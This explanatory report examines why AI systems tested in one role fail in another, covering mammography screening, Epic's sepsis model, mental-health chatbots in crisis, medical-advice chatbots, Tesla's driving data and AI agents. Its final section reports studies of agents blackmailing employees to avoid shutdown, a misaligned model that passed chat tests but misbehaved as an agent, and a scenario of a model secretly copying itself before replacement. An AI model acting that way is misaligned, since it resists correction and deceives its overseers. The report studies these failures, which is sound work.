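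*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) gives the later results. The cancer detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do, with no significant rise in false positives. The AI group also had 12% fewer interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. This difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to show that AI support was no worse than standard reading. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI (by 6.7%), while specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

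That paper notes that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. It interprets this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since some small cancers are harmless. Interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, are better evidence because finding dangerous cancers earlier should reduce their number. The 12% reduction in interval cancers is consistent with a benefit, but the trial can't rule out chance.

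The results are strong evidence for using AI as MASAI did, in a similar programme. They don't show that AI can read mammograms alone, because at least one radiologist read every examination. They also don't show how much work AI would save where only one radiologist already reads each mammogram, since MASAI saved time largely by dropping the second reading. A clinic for women who have found a lump would also differ from MASAI's setting, because cancer would be much more common there and more advanced.

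### Validated for a place and a purpose

Researchers who develop models to predict illness have drawn a practical rule from such problems. In *Targeted validation*, Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) object, as the test theorists did, to calling a model simply "validated". They recommend first choosing the population and setting and then finding data that match, instead of testing a model on whatever data are available.

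T-MACS, for example, is a model that predicts heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain. Its developers built and tested it with data from Manchester hospitals. A London hospital would need a new test, and a study from Australia and New Zealand would give it little evidence. But if a hospital wants to use a model only on the kind of patients in the original data, careful checks within a large enough dataset may be enough, without a study elsewhere.

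When no matching data exist, Sperrin and colleagues recommend describing the "validation gap" between the patients in the test and those in the new role, and reweighting the results where possible. Some gap in time always remains, because a hospital uses a model after testing it. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that no model is ever validated once and for all, because patients and measurements keep changing.

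A model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows what can happen without local tests. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

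Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers conceded that Epic's own analysis was not wrong. But he said the analysis defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The two tests therefore measured different outcomes. At other hospitals, the same model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

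Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the new version is trained on each hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). It had a higher AUC than the first version at all four, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. But more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

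To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Score that catches 60% | Specificity | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
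| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Predicting the share of correct alerts from the base rate alone would also have been wrong. Because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth than at Michigan, about 6% of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct if the model had been no more specific there than at Michigan. The actual figure was 20%.

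Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before patients reach hospital, and that complex patients at specialist centres are harder to assess. Each site also had its own locally tuned version of the model, which may explain part of the difference. The test could have overstated the model's performance, because its alerts may have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that helped to define a sepsis case. The test also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

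The model's usefulness depends on what staff use it for as well as on the hospital. If staff use it to put patients on a watchlist for the rest of their stay, they need to evaluate 4 to 8 alerts for each true case. If they use it to find patients who will develop sepsis within four hours, they need to evaluate 24 to 69. A hospital that approved the model for its watchlist and then used every alert to call a nurse to the bedside would face that extra work even though the software and patients were the same.

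## Chatbots tested for wellbeing and then met by people in crisis

Trials of mental-health chatbots usually measure whether people feel less depressed or anxious after a few weeks. Some of those people will also write to the chatbot when they are thinking about suicide, which changes its role within a single conversation. The outcome that matters then is whether the user stays safe and reaches someone who can help, and the chatbot may have only minutes to respond well. Tessa would have had to take on this role if it had replaced NEDA's helpline. Other chatbots have taken it on through role creep, because distressed people began to use them that way.

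### The Therabot trial

Therabot is a generative AI therapy chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College have worked on since 2019. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) calls their trial the first of any such chatbot. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* reports that the team used Meta advertisements to recruit 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The team gave 106 of them the app and put 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four.

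All three kinds of symptoms improved more with Therabot than on the waiting list. On a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, the average fell by 6.13 points in four weeks for the Therabot group and by 2.63 for the waiting list, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). The 51% reduction in depression that Dartmouth publicised compares Therabot's users only with their own starting scores, so it includes improvement that would have happened anyway. The 3.5-point difference between the groups is a better measure of Therabot's effect.

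The trial provides much less evidence about people in crisis. According to Veeva's *Chatbot for depression anxiety and eating disorders*, a copy of the trial's registration, the team would exclude people under treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis. People with untreated suicidal thoughts could still enter, and some participants did express suicidal thoughts, but the trial was not designed to measure Therabot's effect on people like them.

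People also monitored the participants. Hepburn explains in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* that when Therabot's software detected a possible crisis, a button that connected the user to emergency services or a crisis line began to flash. At the same time, a member of the care team called or texted the user while the chatbot continued the conversation. Clinicians and researchers reviewed the chatbot's replies and contacted participants to correct bad ones.

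Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct the chatbot's replies, such as medical advice. These interventions were rare relative to the roughly 26,000 messages participants sent, but there was about one safety intervention for every seven people with the app. At that rate, a service with 100,000 similar users would need about 14,000 safety interventions, and it could not rely on the trial's safety record without staff to make them.

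Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the study, told Dartmouth that no generative AI agent was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health, and that a study team has to be able to intervene immediately.

*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a smaller 2026 pilot of an early generative chatbot, reports that 8% of participants set off an automated safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and decided that nobody needed a call. That was fast enough for those users, but it could be too slow for someone preparing to overdose.

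### Woebot and the newer trials

Woebot is an older chatbot that taught techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy through scripted conversations. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, describes Woebot's first trial, in which college students used it for two weeks. Compared with a control group given only information, their depression improved more (d of about 0.44), but their anxiety did not.

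Later trials of similar chatbots show the same split. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found a moderate benefit for depression across ten studies with 1,301 participants (d = -0.40, 95% confidence interval -0.62 to -0.17). The effect on anxiety was close to zero across eight studies with 1,161 participants (d = -0.03, -0.15 to 0.09). Depression and anxiety often occur together, and therapists treat both with related techniques. If a benefit for one does not reliably extend to the other, there is little reason to assume it extends to preventing suicide.

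Woebot's makers also tested a change to Woebot while keeping its role the same. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a two-week trial that randomly assigned 160 adults to the scripted Woebot or to a version with generative AI. This design isolates the effect of the new software, but only 81 people used the generative version. Even if none of them had been seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could have been as high as about 1 in 27.

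Trials published in 2026 used more demanding comparators than a waiting list. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a purpose-built therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or assessments alone. Both chatbots reduced depression compared with assessments alone, with almost no difference between the two (d = 0.03). The trial was a pilot, too small to prove them equally good, but it suggests that some of the benefit comes from having any capable chatbot to talk to. ChatGPT, however, has no care team that phones its users.

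ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that, in another trial, distressed university students had less anxiety after 12 weeks with a conversational AI than after face-to-face group therapy. That is a much stronger result than beating a waiting list, but it still concerns students in a planned course of treatment. Even a modest change in who uses a chatbot can matter. For example, Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, reports on a chatbot that did not help people around the time of pregnancy and birth.

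### Testing the response to a crisis

Researchers can test a chatbot's crisis response without putting anyone at risk by writing the user's messages themselves. A team at Wroclaw Medical University tested 29 chatbots this way in 2025. They based their messages on a standard scale for assessing suicide risk, starting with "I feel very depressed" and ending with a user about to take a bottle of pills. Their paper, *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, reports that no chatbot met the criteria for an adequate response. More than half were marginally sufficient and the rest were inadequate.

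Phone numbers were the biggest problem. Most chatbots gave American emergency numbers, and only just over half gave the right one even after the researchers told them where the user was. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 review, summarises the study more favourably, noting that most of the chatbots offered emergency resources. That is accurate, but those resources are of little use to someone in Poland if the phone number doesn't work there.

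Part of the standard is open to dispute, though not the need to give a correct phone number. The Wroclaw team wanted a chatbot to state plainly that it cannot help and that the user must call professionals. Nicholas Jacobson, the psychologist who runs the Therabot laboratory, told Hepburn that he would much rather people kept talking to something they were already willing to use, because ending the conversation could do serious harm. Under the Wroclaw criteria, a chatbot could lose marks for behaviour that Jacobson's team deliberately built in.

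*DistressBench*, a much larger test from the company Scale AI, separates these elements. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) had clinicians and crisis counsellors write the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, a clinician revised a list of things a good reply should do and weighted them by importance, for a total of 6,901 items. Three AI models then judged the replies of 25 leading models by majority vote. On a sample of 75 conversations, the AI judges agreed with individual clinicians slightly more often than the clinicians agreed with one another.

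The best model earned 88.4% of the available weight and the median model 71.4%. Replies that the clinicians had prepared, with the criteria in front of them, earned 98.7%. The scores varied widely by type of behaviour:

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
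| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Direct the user to suitable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Give a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Rein and colleagues also found that in 35.3% of conversations where a model had fully recognised the crisis, it then missed at least one step that the clinician had specified for getting the person help. They examined 200 of the conversations with a missed step and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help, though the advice was often generic or incomplete. The other 5.5% offered none at any point, which works out at about 2% of all recognised crises. That share rises to about 6% if only the final reply is counted.

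The benchmark may also reward length. Longer replies scored higher, and adjusting for this would move the top model to seventh place. But a reply that names a crisis line and sets out a safety plan has to be longer than one that doesn't, so the adjustment may overcorrect.

### Why a warm reply is weak evidence of a safe one

Therabot's users rated their bond with it about as highly as patients rate their bond with a human therapist, but earning that trust and handling a crisis are separate abilities. A compassionate reply only has to suit what the person has just written. To escalate, the chatbot has to notice the risk, ask about it directly, judge how urgent it is, find help that exists where the user lives, and get the user to accept it. It can miss one of these steps even if all its replies are kind.

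Chatbots often fail right after flagging that a user may be at risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, three clinicians each rated 90 conversations between chatbots and users who might be suicidal. Only 1.5% of their ratings recorded a potentially harmful failure to flag possible risk, but 53.3% recorded a failure to establish whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe, and 15.2% recorded a failure to give a specific, valid crisis service that was open at all hours. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review updated in 2026, found that chatbots also had difficulty judging urgency. They agreed reasonably well with experts about very low and very high risk but could not reliably distinguish the levels in between.

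A high compassion score also does little to distinguish a model that handles a crisis well from one that doesn't, because most models in *DistressBench* scored well on compassion. Several passed more than 85% of the compassion criteria but fewer than half of the de-escalation criteria.

The two goals can conflict. Asking "Are you thinking of killing yourself?" or urging someone to phone a stranger interrupts a comforting conversation. Rein and colleagues found some evidence that models lean towards comfort. They showed 22 of the models pairs of replies, only one of which met a criterion the model had failed, and asked which was the better message to send. For 85% of the scoring weight lost on failed criteria, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion when told what the criterion was, but did not prefer that reply when it wasn't told. The models seem able to recognise the missing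 step without considering it an improvement. The researchers leave open whether the clinicians' standard or the models' preference is right.

Filters that block dangerous content do not solve the problem. One model in *DistressBench* returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations, and a test that only checked for harmful content would have counted each of these as a success. The rate was 34.2% in conversations where the user became increasingly agitated, but only 0.8% in those about planning a suicide.

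### More than a million people a week

Far more people in crisis already use general-purpose chatbots than use any helpline. OpenAI estimated in autumn 2025 that, in any given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have a conversation with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) calculates that this would be about 1.35 million people if ChatGPT has 900 million users. By September 2026, more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). At the same rate, at least 1.5 million of them would show such signs each week, whereas NEDA's helpline served nearly 70,000 people in a year.

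The estimate could be too low, because it leaves out people who only hint at what they intend. It could also be too high. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged 1 user in 2,000, a third of the people counted would be false positives. Even so, at this scale a small failure rate would affect many people. Across the models tested in *DistressBench*, 2% of conversations offered no route to help. If ChatGPT failed at that rate, about 30,000 people a week would be affected. ChatGPT may well do better, since the pooled figure includes much weaker models.

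Companies have changed their products in response. NPR reports that most have tightened their safeguards in the past year, so that their chatbots no longer encourage suicide or advise on methods. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to notice indirect warning signs that build up over a conversation, to refuse requests for harmful information, and to direct people to someone they trust, a professional or a local crisis line.

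Independent tests confirm much of this improvement. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models released between May 2024 and July 2026. The newer models responded much better when the crisis was obvious. Results from 2024 or 2025, including those for the 29 chatbots, may therefore make current models look worse than they are.

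Chatbots are still weak at handling less obvious crises. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that most of the models Transluce tested were still too willing to help with farewell notes and fiction about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. Moen's *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (2026) describes an older example, in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave a list of tall bridges to someone who had just lost a job. In such cases the chatbot is wrong to do the task, even if it does it well.

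Eating disorders seem to be even harder for chatbots to handle. In May 2026, Mpathic, which GeekWire says helps AI developers test their models, published benchmarks it had built with clinicians. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the models tested handled explicit suicide risk better than disordered eating, which users often presented as dieting, fitness or discipline.

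Moen notes that an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has discussed how well such products detect suicidality. Some US states now require chatbots to have a crisis protocol.

Better replies may not be enough, because a referral only helps if the person acts on it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a human trained to assess the risk and get them into care. Therabot's care team made that connection by phoning people. A general chatbot usually just gives the user a number to call.

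### When the alternative is no help at all

Supporters of these chatbots make the serious counterargument that even a chatbot that misses steps could be a large improvement for someone who would otherwise be alone. The United States has about 1,600 people with depression or anxiety alone for every available mental-health provider, according to Jacobson. Almost three-quarters of Therabot's users were receiving no other treatment. Chatbots are free or cheap, answer in the middle of the night and don't seem to judge, and some people will tell them things they would tell nobody else.

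Individual stories suggest that chatbots can both help and harm people in crisis. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) gives weight to accounts from people who say ChatGPT helped them through a suicidal crisis, and also counts 11 suicides that reports had linked to chatbots since March 2023. It warns that these links don't prove that chatbots caused the deaths. Such accounts can't establish the net effect, because a death is more likely to make the news than a crisis that someone survives.

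The argument depends on what users would have done without the chatbot. As an invented example, suppose that 10 of every 100 isolated people in crisis would reach human help without a chatbot, and 30 would with one. Among people who have somewhere to turn, suppose that 60 of every 100 would reach help without a chatbot, but only 30 would with one, because the others would talk to it instead. The chatbot then increases the number who reach help only if more than 60% of its users in crisis are isolated. The trials can't provide these figures, because they compared chatbots with waiting lists, assessments or other treatments among people who had signed up for a study.

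It can be hard to tell which group a person belongs to, even afterwards. NPR reported on Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 at 29. She had a therapist, close friends and loving parents, but described her suicidal thoughts only to ChatGPT, which recommended a crisis line. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept Sophie from opening up to anyone else. The nearly 1,800 pages of conversation Sophie left can't show whether she would have told someone if ChatGPT had not existed.

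A lack of other help is a good reason to accept less certain evidence that a chatbot is beneficial, since waiting for a perfect trial also leaves people without support. It is a weaker reason to accept a chatbot that skips known steps, because the developer can also choose between versions of its product, not just between a chatbot and nothing. At least one existing model passes 74.6% of the criteria for de-escalation, while the median model passes 46.0%. That difference matters more for a user with nobody else to turn to, because no one will make up for what the chatbot leaves out.

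## When a system is given more independence than it was tested with

Tests often include people who make up for what a system leaves out. Therabot's care team phoned users who seemed to be in danger, and at least one radiologist read every mammogram in the MASAI trial. The results of such tests measure the system and these people together. If an organisation later removes the people, it loses their contribution, and the earlier results usually don't show how large that was.

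Some of this help is easy to miss. A person who writes an exam question for a chatbot has already decided which facts matter, and a person who marks the answer knows what to look for. Someone who asks the same chatbot about a bad headache at home has neither person's help.

### From exam answers to advising the public

Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford measured how much difference this makes in the study of 1,298 members of the public that Mukundan and colleagues cite. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes the design. The researchers gave scenarios about ten medical conditions directly to three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. They then randomly assigned participants to consult one of the models about a scenario or to use another method, which for most was a search engine. Each participant said what the condition might be and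 where to seek help.

The table combines results from Science News, *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) and DHInsights.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the scenario directly | 94.9% | over 56% |
| People consulting one of the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using other sources | over 40% | no significant difference from the chatbot users |

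The people without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. Chatbot users also tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a doctor who worked on the study explains that the chatbots often mentioned the right condition, but participants didn't always notice or remember it when they answered. Science News adds that people gave information a little at a time, and that partial or irrelevant details easily misled the chatbots.

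In one scenario, the patient had bleeding around the brain. Two participants told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly told them to get medical attention immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it might be a migraine and recommended rest in a dark room. Following that advice could kill someone with this condition. The second participant had not mentioned that the headache was sudden, but a doctor would probably have asked how it started.

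More medical knowledge in the models would have helped very little. The models alone named the right condition 94.9% of the time, while people using them did so 34.5% of the time, or about 36% as often. If the models had known the answer every time and the conversations had lost the same proportion, people would have scored about 36%. A model that asked better questions could have raised the score much more, but the researchers' direct test of the models did not measure that skill.

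Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, call the distance between a vague complaint and a usable description of the problem the "preformulation gap". Closing it is a large part of a doctor's work. In a classic study they cite, doctors diagnosed 80 new outpatients after reading the referral letter and taking the history, and 66 of those diagnoses matched the one they finally accepted. Test writers who put the whole history into a question have therefore already done much of the diagnostic work.

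The models in Bean's study date from 2024, and current ones are much more capable. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four cases, each opening with a short and often harmless-sounding message. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model's first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In one case, the patient wrote that they were throwing up and thought it was food poisoning. The patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, but none of the models asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply.

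When the researchers instructed the models to ask the most important questions first, none of the 12 first replies gave early advice. Even then, only one of the three models immediately asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication. The models did better with the message "chest hurt", which sounds alarming from the start. This was a small demonstration with hand-picked cases and no real patients, but it suggests that the problem in Bean's study persists in later models.

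*Hx2Dx* (2026) tested seven recent models on 1,000 published clinical cases, whose details the models had to piece together through conversation. The best model reached a correct or partly correct diagnosis in 54.4% of cases and the worst in about 22%. Journals tend to publish unusual cases, so these figures aren't comparable with the 94.9% in Bean's study. The benchmark also had no human users, so it didn't capture the mistakes people make when reading a chatbot's answer.

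Some of the measured failures may come from the tests themselves. Hua and colleagues cite an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, recommended care within a day or two, rather than an emergency department visit, for more than half of the emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that such results depend on the test's format as well as the model's ability. If so, a hospital has even more reason to test a chatbot in the form its patients will use, because poor results in another format may be as unreliable a guide as good ones.

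A Chinese trial could show how a newer model performs with real people. It assigned participants to use DeepSeek or a search engine and aimed to recruit 6,360, nearly five times as many as Bean's study. Syfrah, a website that tracks registered trials, lists the trial as completed.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports on a study that Google offered to 5,960 American adults, comparing an ordinary chatbot with two agents that took people through structured preparation for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and about equally safe, and participants who used the agents more often felt prepared. But these people were going to see a doctor afterward, so the study supports using the system to help someone before a professional takes over. It doesn't show what would happen if people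 relied on the system instead of a doctor.

### From supervised to driverless cars

Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), drives the car while a person watches the road and takes over when necessary. Tesla reports one major collision for every 5.3 million miles with the software on, compared with one for every 660,000 miles for the average American driver, according to Electrek. The Next Web points out that the first figure covers only supervised driving.

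The difference matters because the driver prevents some of the crashes that the software would cause. Leaving aside crashes that other people cause, we can write the crash rate as

$$\text{crashes per mile} = m\,(1 - c),$$

where m is the rate of software mistakes that would cause a crash if nobody intervened, and c is the share of those crashes that the driver prevents. A supervised crash rate gives only the product of the two terms.

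Suppose one version of the software makes a mistake every 100,000 miles that would cause a major collision if the driver didn't intervene, and drivers prevent 98 of every 100 of these collisions. Another version makes such a mistake every million miles, and drivers prevent 80 of every 100. (These figures are invented.) Both versions have one major collision per 5 million supervised miles, so we couldn't tell them apart from their supervised records. Without a driver, the first would crash almost seven times as often as the average American, while the second would crash about a third less often.

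The driver's share can also change while the software stays the same. The Next Web reports that the European Transport Safety Council has warned about drivers relying too much on Tesla's system. If drivers pay less attention as they come to trust the software, c falls.

Tesla's own evidence shows that drivers contribute to its safety results. *Article 39*, Tesla's dashboard of safety evidence, covers 513 million lane changes that the software made in North America. The driver-monitoring system had issued a warning in the previous seven seconds in only 2.5% of them. Tesla presents this as a sign that drivers were highly attentive. That is useful evidence for supervised driving, but it also means that attentive people were watching the software during most of those lane changes.

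Tesla has a reasonable argument for using its supervised data. It says the fairest comparison is between its own cars with the software on and its own cars with a person driving, because both groups use the same vehicles and recording equipment. It uses national crash statistics only as a second comparison, and acknowledges that differences in reporting could bias them either way. The comparison within Tesla's fleet is more relevant to a customer deciding whether to use the software under supervision. However, it is weakened because drivers choose when to switch the software on and may drive themselves in difficult conditions. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, rejects an earlier version of Tesla's claims altogether, arguing that the fine print undermines them.

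Supervised miles also help developers improve the software by exposing it to rare situations and showing where drivers have to step in. In January 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company needed about 10 billion miles of driving data to achieve safe unsupervised driving, according to Electrek. That is a plausible reason to collect the data, but reaching the total would not show that the resulting software was safe without supervision.

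Official reports don't supply the missing number either. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, explain that American authorities collect such data to monitor testing and investigate incidents, not to compare systems. California, for example, required companies testing autonomous cars to report each disengagement, when the car leaves automated mode. But companies tested on different roads and in different ways, so a low rate could reflect an easy route. A cautious driver may also raise the count by taking over when the car would have coped. To estimate m from takeovers, a company would have to work out what would have happened if the driver had not taken over each time.

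Crash counts have a different problem, which Lin and colleagues call an exposure mismatch. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration collects crash reports, but a system that drives more miles has more chances to crash. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports a monthly record of 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026) reports that subscriptions to the supervised software grew by 67% in a year, over roughly the same period. Crashes could therefore have reached a record without the software getting worse.

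Dividing crashes by miles removes that problem but leaves others. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a critic's blog post, Motorhead (2026) finds that crashes rose faster than miles driven. The post also reports that city and other non-highway driving grew from 36% to 42% of the supervised miles. City driving is harder, so the change in roads may explain part of the increase in crashes per mile. Lin and colleagues call this a domain mismatch.

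Records from cars without a driver are much better evidence on this question, but they are few and easy to misread. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla estimates that the average driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles. TechSpot notes that each of the early robotaxis carried a safety monitor in the front passenger seat, so they weren't fully independent. The comparison may also be unfair to Tesla, since human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported. After adjusting for this, TechSpot puts the human rate at one crash every 200,000 miles, which is still much lower than the robotaxis' rate.

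By July 2026 Tesla had removed the monitors from part of its fleet, and its head of AI cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026). Even if that meant no major collisions, the true rate of major collisions could still have been as high as one every 127,000 miles, about five times the average driver's rate. 苏 reports that the driverless total had grown to about 2 million miles by the end of September.

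Tesla's Cybercab, a car built for driverless service, began carrying passengers in Austin on 3 September. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts eight crashes in its first two months, but this total mixes two roles. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that only four of them happened in driverless service, all at about 8 kilometres an hour or less. The two with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver on board. Motorhead found five cases in the crash reports in which remote operators had intervened, so "driverless" cars may still have human help.

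Waymo, which runs a larger robotaxi service, has better evidence for this role. It claims 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than the average human driver over 127 million fully autonomous miles, according to Fortune (2026). Those miles were driven with no one in the driver's seat, so the result doesn't have to be extrapolated from supervised driving. It still depends on whether the human drivers in the comparison faced similar roads and conditions. David Zipper, a transport researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in Bloomberg that we don't yet know whether an equivalent human-driven trip is more or less likely to end in a crash. Lin and colleagues add that only the operator has the detailed mileage data for a good comparison, but it also has an interest in the outcome.

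Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that Tesla has promised unsupervised driving in customers' own cars next year. Tesla has evidence from many of the roads those customers use, but it was collected with a driver watching. Its evidence from driving without a driver watching comes from robotaxis, which only operate in limited areas, so we can't tell from either source how the software performs alone on roads outside those areas.

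### From chat to agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to software (a "scaffold") that gives it tools, memory and permission to act. In a chat, a bad answer usually does harm only if someone acts on it, so the user has a chance to notice the problem. An agent can send an email or delete a file itself, so the user may not get that chance.

Safety tests for chatbots often check whether a model recognises an explicit harmful request and declines it in words. An agent may never receive such a request. Suppose a company asks one to free up storage space, and the oldest files are the only copies of its customers' medical records. A model that would refuse a request to destroy medical records might still delete these files, because it hasn't been told what they contain.

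*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) describes several studies that compared models in conversation with agents built on the same models. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models usually refused harmful requests in conversation, but that the agents often carried out the same actions, even when nobody had tried to get around the models' safeguards. Kumar and colleagues found much the same with agents that use a web browser.

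MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a misaligned model, one with harmful tendencies, standard safety training based on human feedback. The model then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. A developer who looked only at the chat results would have concluded that the training worked.

In another study, by Lynch and colleagues, agents from all the leading developers sometimes blackmailed company employees to avoid a shutdown, in up to 96% of cases. The users had asked for nothing harmful, so a refusal test could not have found this behaviour. These studies used older models, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that nobody yet knows how much chat and agent behaviour usually differ.

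Many safety tests are even further from an agent's work, because the model only has to say what it would do. In one item, the model plays a babysitter and must say whether it would keep the child safe or expose the child to something lethal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young compare such tests to personality questionnaires. A questionnaire measures extraversion only if people who score high on it also behave like extraverts. Likewise, a model's answers are evidence of its safety as an agent only if they match what the agent does.

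They argue that using such answers to judge an agent's safety requires two assumptions. The answers have to generalise from the bare model to the model inside a scaffold, and from the described situations to the many real ones the agent will meet. They concentrate on the assumption about scaffolds and give four reasons to doubt it:

| | Model answering a questionnaire | Agent at work |
|---|---|---|
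| Input | A short description that states the moral problem | Emails, files and messages, most of them irrelevant |
| Output | Usually a choice between a few given options | Long sequences of actions, each of which may look harmless |
| Interaction | One reply | Many steps, with feedback from the environment |
| Processing | No memory of earlier sessions | A scaffold that adds memory, planning and reasoning |

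In one example, a model learns that its developer will replace it the next day with a version that has had more safety training. The questionnaire explains this in a few sentences, mentions that the model could secretly copy itself, and asks whether it would. An agent at the company would find the news in an email about a software update, among lunch plans and a fire-safety policy, and nobody would ask it whether it planned to copy itself.

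Models also tend to change their answers when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. If two wordings lead a model to give different predictions of what it would do in the same situation, at least one prediction must be wrong. Averaging the answers doesn't solve this, because there is no meaningful average of copying itself and not copying itself.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite a scaffold that raised a model's success rate on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. This shows that scaffolds can change what a model is able to do, but their argument is about what a model tends to do, and an agent could become much better at puzzles without becoming any more willing to cause harm. The direct comparisons of chat and agent behaviour support their case better.

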